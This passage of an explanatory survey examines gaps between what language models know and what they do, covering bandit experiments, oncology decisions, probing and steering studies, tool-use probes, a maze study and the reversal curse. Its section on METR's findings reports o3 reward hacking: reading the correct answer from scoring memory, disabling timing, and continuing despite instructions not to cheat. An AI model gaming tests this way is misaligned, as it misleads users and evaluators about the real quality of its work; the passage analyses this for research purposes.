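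DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small model that learned to reason from a larger model's output, showed the opposite pattern to Mixtral. Against partners who never changed their move, its regret in rock, paper, scissors was 0.074, slightly better than the simple program's. But it predicted only 63.7% of the moves, and acting on its predictions would have given it a regret of 0.544. It played better than Mixtral but predicted worse, which looks like a double dissociation. However, a change of format alone cut Mixtral's prediction accuracy from 96.7% to 33.5%, so a firm conclusion would require testing both models in the same format. The DeepSeek model's good play also didn't extend to a partner who reacted to its moves, against whom its regret was 0.906.

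*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models, including several more recent ones, on real conversations such as counselling sessions. In one task, the models read part of a conversation and chose the best description of what a speaker believed, wanted or felt. Most got at least 80% right. In the other task, they saw only a description of the speaker's state of mind and chose which of four continuations came next. Most scored close to or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%.

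The second task is much harder for reasons unrelated to using knowledge about minds. The models don't see the conversation, and their scores rose steadily as Yadav and colleagues restored it. The human checkers also disagreed about so many items that the researchers kept only 54.3%. An expert answered a sample of 20 of the remaining items perfectly, so the task is possible. Choosing a continuation is still prediction, which Riemer and colleagues would call literal theory of mind. Gemini 3 Pro's score shows that at least one recent model can predict behaviour from a state of mind, but it doesn't measure how well the model would choose its own replies.

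### Working out which button to press

In the games against a partner, the model gave its prediction and its move in response to separate requests. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a gap between what a model said and what it did within a single response. They used a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which the player doesn't know. Pressing the button that has done best so far is likely to earn a good reward now, but trying another might reveal a better button.

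A well-known rule for balancing the two, called the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score and always presses the one with the highest. In its standard form, the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after 10 presses, green has paid 0.5 on average over 8 presses and blue has paid 0.2 over 2. Green scores 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and blue scores 0.2 + 1.52 = 1.72, so the rule picks blue, because the player knows so little about it. A button that nobody has pressed comes before both, since dividing by zero presses makes its bonus infinite.

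Schmied and colleagues told Google's Gemma2 27B to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 button presses each. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it scored highest really had the highest score. The table shows the results as shares of all presses.

| Reasoning | Pressed the highest-scoring button | Pressed the highest-scoring button among those already tried | Pressed another button |
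|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Wrong | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

Schmied and colleagues report that the model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, although the top row adds up to about 90%. When the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the right button only about 24% of the time. In about 64% of these cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, which the researchers call the greedy choice. The greedy choice can differ from the right one only while some button remains untried. So the model's usual mistake was to work out that it should try a new button and then press one it had already tried.

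Most explanations that fit the Mary story don't work here. The prompt included an instruction to act on the scores, so the model didn't have to infer that they were relevant. It had also already calculated them, and the results were available when it chose a button. A bias towards familiar buttons is a more plausible explanation. In games with 10 buttons, Gemma2 27B had tried only 6.5 of them on average after 50 presses. The much smaller Gemma2 2B mostly repeated whichever button appeared most often in the prompt, even when that button gave low rewards.

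The calculation did seem to have some influence, because the model pressed the right button about four times as often when its reasoning was correct as when it was wrong. But this comparison doesn't control for difficulty, and a position that is easy to calculate may also be easy to play.

Greedy play isn't always a bad decision. In games with 20 buttons and only 50 presses, Gemma2 9B and 27B had less regret than the UCB rule, because the rule uses many of the presses to try out different buttons. A model that preferred to collect rewards early could have a reason to ignore its scores, though it would still be disobeying the instruction to act on them.

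### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned high rewards more likely. The models wrote their own reasoning before each press. After training, both had less regret, and the 2B model tried about 12% more of the buttons. When its prompt showed a button repeated no more than 10 times, the 2B model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70% before training. A 1-point bonus during training for each untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

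Without written reasoning, the trained 2B model barely reached the level of the untrained model with reasoning. Training also helped outside bandit problems. Training the 2B model on noughts and crosses raised its average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, and it went from losing almost every game against a perfect opponent to drawing.

It is less clear whether training made the models follow their own calculations. The researchers measured the gap between calculation and choice in Gemma2 27B, which they didn't train. A model can also get better at bandits just by learning to press new buttons early. Copying an expert worked even better than reinforcement learning, and models that learned from games played by the UCB rule nearly matched the rule whether or not the examples included reasoning. So a model can learn to make the right choice without first writing down a calculation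 to follow. *When Greedy Wins* reports that models trained on bandits with both methods did better than untrained models, but that training also biased them towards options that had already given rewards.

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in small models that search scientific papers for answers. The models can correctly identify the section likely to contain the answer but keep repeating the same search elsewhere. The researchers trained models to draft a plan before acting, with separate rewards for the plan and for carrying it out. A model with 3 billion weights then did about as well as one with 32 billion on a measure that combines accuracy with the number of steps. They didn't measure how often a model ignored its own plan, so the improvement could have come from better plans rather than following them more closely.

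### The right treatment in the reasoning but not in the decision

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 2,005 decisions about cancer patients. They took 1,586 from treatment guidelines and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. A program that used no language model compared each answer with the expected one. It also flagged items where the model's reasoning mentioned the right next step but its decision wasn't fully correct. The share of items flagged ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus.

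The mismatch often occurred when a guideline allowed two or three treatments. The model named the right one, then requested more information instead of choosing it. Zhang and colleagues call these failures of decision rather than gaps in knowledge, but a model that lists three treatments may not have identified which one is right. Two oncologists agreed with 93.1% of the program's verdicts in a sample they checked, but they judged whether the decisions were correct, not whether the reasoning favoured the right step. In the colorectal cases, the expected answer was whatever the patient's doctor had done. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could have good reasons to consider that treatment and reject it.

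Two of the nine models committed to a course of action much more readily than the others. Zhang and colleagues counted a commitment as unsafe if the model acted when it should have stopped to get information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible.

| Model | Committed to a course of action | Unsafe commitments | Correct on guideline items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33.0% | 20.9% | 15.8% |
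| GPT-5.5 | 27.0% | 20.6% | 30.2% |
| The other seven | 5.2–9.0% | 4.2–7.7% | 23.0–37.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap between reasoning and decision, but also the lowest score on the guideline items. When a model discusses several treatments and then hesitates, the right answer is in its reasoning, so the program flags the item. A model that quickly settles on a wrong treatment may never mention the right one, and then its error doesn't add to the gap. Committing more readily can therefore reduce the gap by replacing hesitation with wrong decisions. The previous version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped to ask for evidence 155 times and got 23.0% of the guideline items right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stopped 4 times and got 15.8% right.

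A fairer measure would count only the cases where the model found the right step, as the bandit table does. If we assume that every correct decision came with the right step in the reasoning, Qwen 3.6-Plus failed to act on that step in a little over a fifth of the cases where it found it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in about a sixth. By this rough estimate, Qwen's gap is about one and a half times Gemini's, not three times.

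Caution may also explain much of the hesitation. About 84% of the guideline items require the model to request information before acting, and a wrong cancer treatment can do serious harm. A model that names a suitable treatment but requests another test may be using all its knowledge and giving more weight to avoiding a mistake. Researchers could check this by telling the model that no further tests are possible and it must choose a treatment. If it then chose the one it had named, it would already have had the knowledge and held back for another reason.

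### A coding agent that takes a shortcut

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) has a clearer example of a model acting against something it can state. METR, which tests what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Scoring software would time the program and compare its output with the correct answer. o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The code also disabled a step the software needed for accurate timing, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 whether this adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no 10 times out of 10.

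This resembles the Mary story, except that o3 gets a high score by taking the shortcut, while a model gains nothing by getting Mary's behaviour wrong. If o3 had not considered the user's wishes, telling it about them should have helped. If a high score outweighed those wishes, telling it would make little difference, but removing the benefit of the shortcut should end the behaviour.

METR tried the instructions on another task that o3 often cheated on. It added one of three instructions to the prompt, telling the model to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack (exploit flaws in the scoring). None had much effect, and o3 still planned a shortcut in most of its 20 attempts with each instruction. It did the same in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. These results make it unlikely that o3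 merely overlooked the user's wishes. The evidence is weaker if o3 didn't realise that its particular shortcut counted as cheating. An instruction that named the shortcut would settle that.

A strong habit could produce the same results as an aim. METR points out that its tests gave o3 no actual reward, so any preference for high scores must have come from training, where shortcuts may have been rewarded. In one set of programming problems, the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. That looks more like a habit carried over from training, although a model that was aiming for a high score and was wrong about the files would do the same. But o3 cheated over 43 times as often in a set of tasks where it could see the whole scoring program as in another set where it usually couldn't. This suggests that it responded to opportunities, but METR notes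 that those tasks may also have been harder and used different software to run the model.

How often this happens depends on the tasks. METR found shortcuts in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks and in every run of one particular task. It also saw similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so not every shortcut was a failure to act on what the model knew. The model may also have treated some tasks as puzzles where finding a loophole is part of the challenge.

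Even the ten "no" answers don't establish what o3 had worked out before it wrote the code. METR asked afterwards, with the finished plan in the prompt, and the question drew attention to the user's intention, so o3 may have first judged the plan when it read the question. A controlled experiment would ask some copies of o3 beforehand whether returning the stored answer would be acceptable, ask others an unrelated question, and then give all of them the task. If the copies that had just said no took the shortcut as often as the rest, failure to consider the user's wishes could not explain why they took it. Varying whether the shortcut improved the score would then help show whether they took it for the score or out of habit.

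## Evidence from inside the model

With an open model, researchers can record the activations while the model is making a choice and look for the relevant fact in them, instead of relying on the answers it gives afterwards, as METR did with o3. This is the most direct way to check whether a model represents a fact but has no path from that representation to its choice.

### How a probe learns to read a fact

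Most probes are linear. A linear probe takes the numbers *h*₁, *h*₂, … *h*ₙ that a layer produces, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds up the results and a constant:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

For the Mary story, a high score could mean "unaware" and a low score "aware". A standard formula turns the score into a probability, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible across a set of example stories. The trained weights also define the direction in the space of possible activations along which the score rises fastest.

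A linear probe on one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 weights, so with only a few hundred stories it can almost always fit its training labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test it on stories left out of training. They often split the stories into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. A probe can still score well without detecting awareness. If every unaware shopper buys a can and every aware one buys a transparent packet, the probe can tell them apart by detecting cans.

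If a probe passes a well-designed test of this kind, the activations carry enough information to tell whether Mary is aware, but the model may never have drawn that conclusion. The activations must carry some trace of "sealed can" and "mould inside" because the model has read the story, and the probe could learn to combine the two itself. Even if the model did draw the conclusion, its prediction may not depend on it. For example, a probe might also detect that the story takes place on a Tuesday, even though the day has no bearing on whether Mary pays.

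### Whether the probe did the work itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity.

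| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

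*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it always has the same label in the control task, so memorising is the best strategy. A better control targets the specific shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which activations from a chain of thought would work when transplanted. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 28 AUROC points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

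The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. This addresses the concern that the probe learned the property itself instead of reading it from the representation, but a model can encode a property without using it.

### Removing or editing a representation

Testing the use condition that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief requires editing the model's activations. They note that such tests are simplest with grammar, where the right output is obvious. If researchers edit the activations so that the model represents "People" as singular, and the model uses that representation, it should continue with "is" instead of "are".

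Researchers can make such an edit in several ways. They can remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction, after which the probe gives every story the same score. They can also push the activations along that direction, which is called steering, or copy activations from one run of the model into another, which is called patching. Steering the activations for Mary's story towards "aware" should make the model more likely to predict that she will report the mould, if its prediction depends on that representation.

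Almost any large disturbance changes what a model writes, so a changed output isn't enough evidence by itself. Researchers need to compare the edit with one of the same size in a random direction. An unchanged output is even harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information along other directions, or later layers may restore it. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point about removing one direction: "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". As a precaution, researchers can train a new probe after the removal. If the new probe can still read the fact, the model may be able to as well.

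Edits of this general kind can succeed. For example, altering activations linked to confidence changed how often Gemma 3 27B declined to answer questions. But many of the best-known findings about hidden knowledge come from probes alone.

### Right answers that the model doesn't give

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether four small models had answered questions from ten datasets correctly. They found that information about correctness is concentrated in the words of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For one Mistral model on trivia questions, the probes had an AUROC of 0.71 at the end of the response and 0.85 at the answer. The best score based on the model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75.

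Under this approach, a model has knowledge it doesn't show if its activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its output does. Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among several answers to the same question. They report that a model can encode the right answer and still often give a wrong one.

Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe which judges single answers might be detecting uncertainty. A model's activations could show that it was guessing Connecticut's capital without showing what the capital is. One of Orgad and colleagues' results supports this worry, because their probe already reached 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had answered. The probes also failed to carry over between tasks that need different skills, such as recalling facts and judging the tone of a review. This is evidence against a single internal mark of truth,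 which would better fit Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition.

Gekhman and colleagues' definition avoids much of the problem because it compares right and wrong answers to the *same* question. One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers scored two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones for Gemma 2 9B, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

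| How the answers get their scores | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tie) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

Across three models, the probe's average score on this measure was 40% higher than the best output-based method's, in relative terms (a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, for example). The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's gap was small because it did well when asked whether a given answer was correct. Judging an answer is a kind of report, so the model can state some of the knowledge that looks hidden when it is shown the answer, but doesn't use that knowledge when it has to produce one.

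The gap in usable answers is smaller than 40% suggests. The models answered an average of 21.2% of the questions correctly with their standard way of choosing words. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the probe picked the best of 1,000 sampled answers, and would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Some of the gap may exist because the probe, unlike the output-based scores, was trained on labelled answers to the same four kinds of question. The study involved no edits, so it can't explain why the information fails to reach the output.

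### Ranking hazards and flagging them

The probe in the Volvo example ranked every pair of answers correctly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 46.5% and the other answers less than 10%. A 50% cutoff would have rejected all six. A probe can therefore rank answers perfectly and still fail to identify any of the correct ones.

The 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues report compares two different measures. They subtract the share of medical hazards that Qwen 2.5 7B flagged (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). Unlike an AUROC, a detection rate depends on how readily the system raises an alarm. A model that called every patient an emergency would detect 100% of hazards with an AUROC of only 50%. Subtracting that detection rate from a probe's AUROC could give a negative gap even if the probe ranked cases far better than the model.

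There are two fairer comparisons. The first uses AUROC, which for a system that only answers yes or no is the average of its detection rate and the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. Qwen detected 45.1% of hazards and left 84.4% of harmless cases alone, so its AUROC is 64.8%, about 33 points below the probe's. The second compares the accuracy of their decisions. The probe made 15 errors in 400 cases (96.25% accuracy), while Qwen made 119. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, it would have detected 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%.

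A large gap remains, but part of it comes from how the researchers scored Qwen's advice. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". It missed advice addressed to the care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, so at least 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed weren't clear misses. The hazards also included 21 privacy cases. A reply that correctly warned against sharing a relative's records would have counted as a miss unless it contained one of the listed phrases.

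The probe's result needs a similar check. One doctor wrote half of the study's cases, and 66% of those were hazardous, compared with only 6% of the other half, which were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only whether the doctor had written the case would reach an AUROC of about 83%. This shortcut can't explain the whole result, because a probe with only 15 errors must have classified at least 185 of the 200 doctor-written cases correctly. But a probe on the earliest layer did almost as well as the best one, with an AUROC of 96.4%. The researchers averaged the activations over all the words in a case, so at that layer the probe may have detected little more than the presence of alarming words. Training a classifier on word counts would show how well those words alone identify hazardous cases.

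Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that refers cases to a human. How the probe detects dangerous cases may not matter for that purpose. But the evidence that the model itself had recognised the danger and failed to act on it is weaker than the 98.2% figure suggests.

### Attempts to correct the advice from inside

Basu and colleagues also tried to make the models flag more hazards by editing their activations. One of the two models, Steerling-8B, passes its computations through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that researchers can turn up or down. For the other, Qwen, they trained a second network to break the activations into simpler features, and turned up the 20 most associated with hazards. They also steered Qwen along the direction from its average activation for missed hazards to its average for detected ones.

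| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features turned up | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

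The Steerling edits did no better than random changes. Turning up Qwen's hazard features changed nothing, and neither did turning up random features, so the edit may have been too weak to affect the output. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. Steering worked best, although at a strength of 1 it corrected no more missed hazards than it introduced. Basu and colleagues ran no random comparison at strength 10, and they report hazards gained and lost but not how many harmless cases the steered model began to flag. A model that had become more likely to flag any case would also have corrected some misses.

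They conclude that current methods can't reliably turn internal knowledge into correct output. That fits the results, but the edits are a poor test of whether Qwen uses the information the probe read. The steering direction depended on which hazards the first keyword search had counted as missed. Since about half of those weren't clear misses, the direction partly separated two ways of phrasing advice. It also only partly overlapped with the direction that separates hazardous cases from harmless ones. Steering along that second direction, with a random comparison and a count of false alarms, would be a better test.

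### Needing a tool and calling it

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly for the missing path. The researchers gave four small models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. Because one model may need a tool where another doesn't, they first had each model try every question ten times without help. If it got any attempt wrong, they counted the tool as necessary for that question.

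The models' decisions about whether to use a tool didn't match their needs in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Unnecessary tool calls are less serious than missed ones. Most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches in arithmetic were calculator calls it didn't need, which do little harm when the calculator is free. Llama-3.2-3B, however, failed to use the calculator in 75% of the problems where it needed one.

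The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both often worked, though the first did much worse on factual questions. The researchers then compared the two probes' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The directions partly agreed in some middle layers but were nearly perpendicular at the last layer, just before the model writes its first word. In Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model that the researchers tested separately, the last-layer cosine was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

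The near-zero cosines show that the directions for "I need a tool" and "call the tool" have almost no alignment. They don't show that the model keeps the two apart, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of two random directions in *n* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.011, and the measured values are only about two standard deviations from zero.

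Two probes can have perpendicular directions and still always agree. For example, if two of the numbers in a layer are always equal, a probe that reads only the first gives the same answers as a probe that reads only the second, even though their directions are perpendicular. The model could also have used the information about whether it needs a tool in an earlier layer, where the directions were closer, and no longer need it by the end.

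For each question, Cheng and colleagues also compared whether the model needed the tool, what the first probe read, and what the model did. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need, the probe had read the need correctly. They conclude that the failure lies mainly between recognition and action. But their method favours this conclusion, because they trained the probe to predict whether the model actually needed the tool. If the probe had predicted this perfectly, *every* mismatch would have counted as a failure to act, whatever the model had recognised. Their comments on the arithmetic task suggest that the probe may have learned only that longer sums are harder.

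Steering gave clearer results. Pushing the activations along the "call" direction changed between 66% and 100% of the mismatched decisions as intended, which confirms that the direction affects the action. The researchers didn't steer along the "need" direction, on the grounds that no output faithfully shows what a model recognises internally. But they could have measured whether the model called the tool, which is the output that matters here. If steering towards "need" led to more calls, that would show that the "need" direction can affect the decision to call.

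They used the "need" probe to control the models from outside, forcing a call when the probe indicated one was necessary and blocking it otherwise. Mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The information was therefore good enough to act on, though here a separate program acted on it.

The models could not report this information well. When Cheng and colleagues asked them to say whether they needed a tool before solving a problem, their answers in arithmetic scored between 0.07 and 0.23 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to all 817 factual questions. Yet the models mostly acted on their answers, contradicting them less than 14% of the time in six of the eight combinations of model and task. This is the opposite of the Mary story, in which the report is right but the action doesn't follow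 from it. Asking the question also changed what the models did in up to 49% of cases, so reporting before a choice can influence the choice.

### Belief, value and regret in a maze

A model that walks into a wall may be wrong about where it is, prefer the wrong destination, or fail to act on what it has worked out. Okcu and colleagues tried to separate the third failure from the first two, using 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b through one maze with 39 open cells.

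The researchers first decoded a belief from the model's activations. One probe estimated the model's position, and two others estimated whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes give a probability for every possible situation. In situations the position probe hadn't been trained on, it identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before the model reasoned, and came within one step 95.5% of the time. After the reasoning, those figures fell to 13.1% and 60.8%. The prompt showed the whole maze with coordinates, so these figures may reflect the probe's limits as much as the model's.

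Okcu and colleagues then inferred the model's preferences from its moves. They gave each situation a value, assumed that the model tends to move towards situations with higher values, and adjusted the values until its actual moves were as probable as possible. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning because it works back from behaviour to rewards, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

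With a belief and a set of values, they could calculate how much the model lost by its choice. In an example they constructed, the model moves right without being certain where it is. Averaged over its possible positions, moving right is worth 2.47 and moving up, the best single move, is worth 3.95. If it could learn its position before choosing, it could expect 5.34. Its total regret is 5.34 − 2.47 = 2.87, which splits into two parts:

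- The belief–action gap is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48. The model could have avoided this loss by acting on the belief it had.
- The value of better information is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39. Only knowing its position could have avoided this loss.

The table shows the averages over all 3,194 decisions. For the "before" column, the researchers made the model choose a move without any reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
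|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of better information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves fit its beliefs better, though the beliefs became less precise. Written reasoning also helped in the experiments on stated probabilities. But a vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the decoded belief is spread over many positions, each move is good in some and bad in others, so the moves' average values are closer together and no move looks very wrong. Vagueness also raises the value of better information. Total regret is less affected by this shift between its parts, and it fell much less than the gap did. In situations the probes hadn't been trained on, it fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

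The inferred values are an even weaker point. In situations held back for testing, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. If the values are wrong, a move that made sense by the model's real preferences looks like a failure to act on its belief. The gap could therefore be smaller after reasoning partly because the inferred values fit better. Okcu and colleagues caution that the method recovers an inferred set of preferences, not the model's true ones.

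### Correct reports and wrong moves

The three cases in which the model reported a wall and walked into it don't depend on the inferred values or the probes. But the researchers asked about the wall in a separate prompt, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked.

To compare the model's reports with its choices more closely in time, Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning in 46 decisions and asked which move it preferred. They asked six factual questions at the same points: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether the model had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers became right or wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

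So the model's choice can get worse while it stays right about its surroundings. A worse choice doesn't always mean that the model ignored what it reported, because the best route also depends on parts of the maze beyond the nearest walls. Walking into a wall it has reported is a clearer failure, but there are only three examples.

### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tested what could change the model's move. They showed it the maze from one position, followed by the beginning of the reasoning it had written at another position, where it had moved in a different direction. The model mostly followed the reasoning from the other position. The move that matched this reasoning had an average probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move that matched the actual position.

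Adding a single sentence could change the model's move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and inserted a claim that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time when it gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

Editing activations had a much smaller effect. The researchers edited the activations for a stretch of up to 12 word fragments at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could measure how decided the model was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random change of the same size. Replacing all the activations in that stretch with those from another run produced the other run's move in 20.8% of cases.

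This fits the idea that a model can use a fact written in the prompt more easily than one in its activations, and it suggests why reminders help. But the comparison is uneven. The added sentence named a move and called it correct, which is closer to an instruction than to a fact about the maze. It was also available to every later layer, while each activation edit changed a limited part of the computation. The probe measured how *decided* the model was, so there was no strong reason to expect that editing the same place would control which move it chose. Okcu and colleagues had no edit known to work on this model, and they don't claim that the information is unused.

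Added text can change a choice that the activations already favour, but this doesn't mean that the model chooses by writing its choice down. In 753 decisions where the reasoning stated a final move, the model's preference had almost always settled earlier, typically 523 word fragments before the statement.

All of these results come from one model with 20 billion weights, and the main ones come from a single maze. None of the edits changed the model's representation of a wall. An experiment could make the model represent an open direction as blocked, then check both its answer and its next move. This would show whether the answer and the move depend on the same representation.

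## Experiments that teach a model a fact and test where it is used

Researchers can also teach a model a new fact, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of texts. If they invent the fact, they know its exact wording and how often it appeared in the training texts. They can check that the model can state the fact, so ignorance can't explain a failure to use it. If the model does use the fact, that is stronger evidence that it worked out the consequences than it would be with a real fact, because it can't have memorised consequences nobody has written about.

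A model may use a fact it learned from a few dozen similar sentences differently from one that appeared in thousands of contexts during its original training. A failure in these experiments may therefore result from how the fact was taught rather than from a general limit on how models use what they know.

### Facts that work in one direction

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts with the description before the name, each worded in 30 ways. The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when a new question gave the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name.

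For another 30 facts, the training text put the name first. The model then got 50.0% of questions right when they kept that order and none when they reversed it. In the reversed questions, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders didn't help.

This is less surprising given that models learn by predicting each word from the ones before it. Training on a sentence that begins with the description makes the model more likely to produce the name after the description, but not the description after the name.

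Real facts show a similar pattern. Berglund and colleagues collected 1,573 pairs of celebrities and parents that GPT-4 had named. Given the parent, GPT-4 could name the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This result is more tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names appeared in GPT-4's training data.

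Both questions about Uriah Hawthorne ask for the fact directly, so the reversal curse is a failure to report a fact rather than a failure to use one the model can report. It is the clearest example of a fact tied to one form of question. As that explanation predicts, models have no trouble with the reversal when the fact is in the prompt. Different training also helps. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed a small model's training data and raised its success from almost zero to 50%.

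*Physics of Language Models* (2023), by Allen-Zhu and Li, reports a failure that is closer to the one in the Mary story. Models that had learned a person's birth month, such as October, could give it when asked. But they couldn't reliably work out whether the month's number was even or odd, or which of two people's birth months came later in the year, unless they wrote the months down first. They also needed examples of this written reasoning in training.

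### Two facts that don't combine

Answering a two-hop question takes one fact to find a middle term and another to get from that term to the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about fictional couples. One document stated that Russ is married to Hay, and a separate one that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question was "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

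With a chain of thought, each step repeats something the model did in training:

1. The model reads "Russ" and a word for marriage, and writes "Hay".
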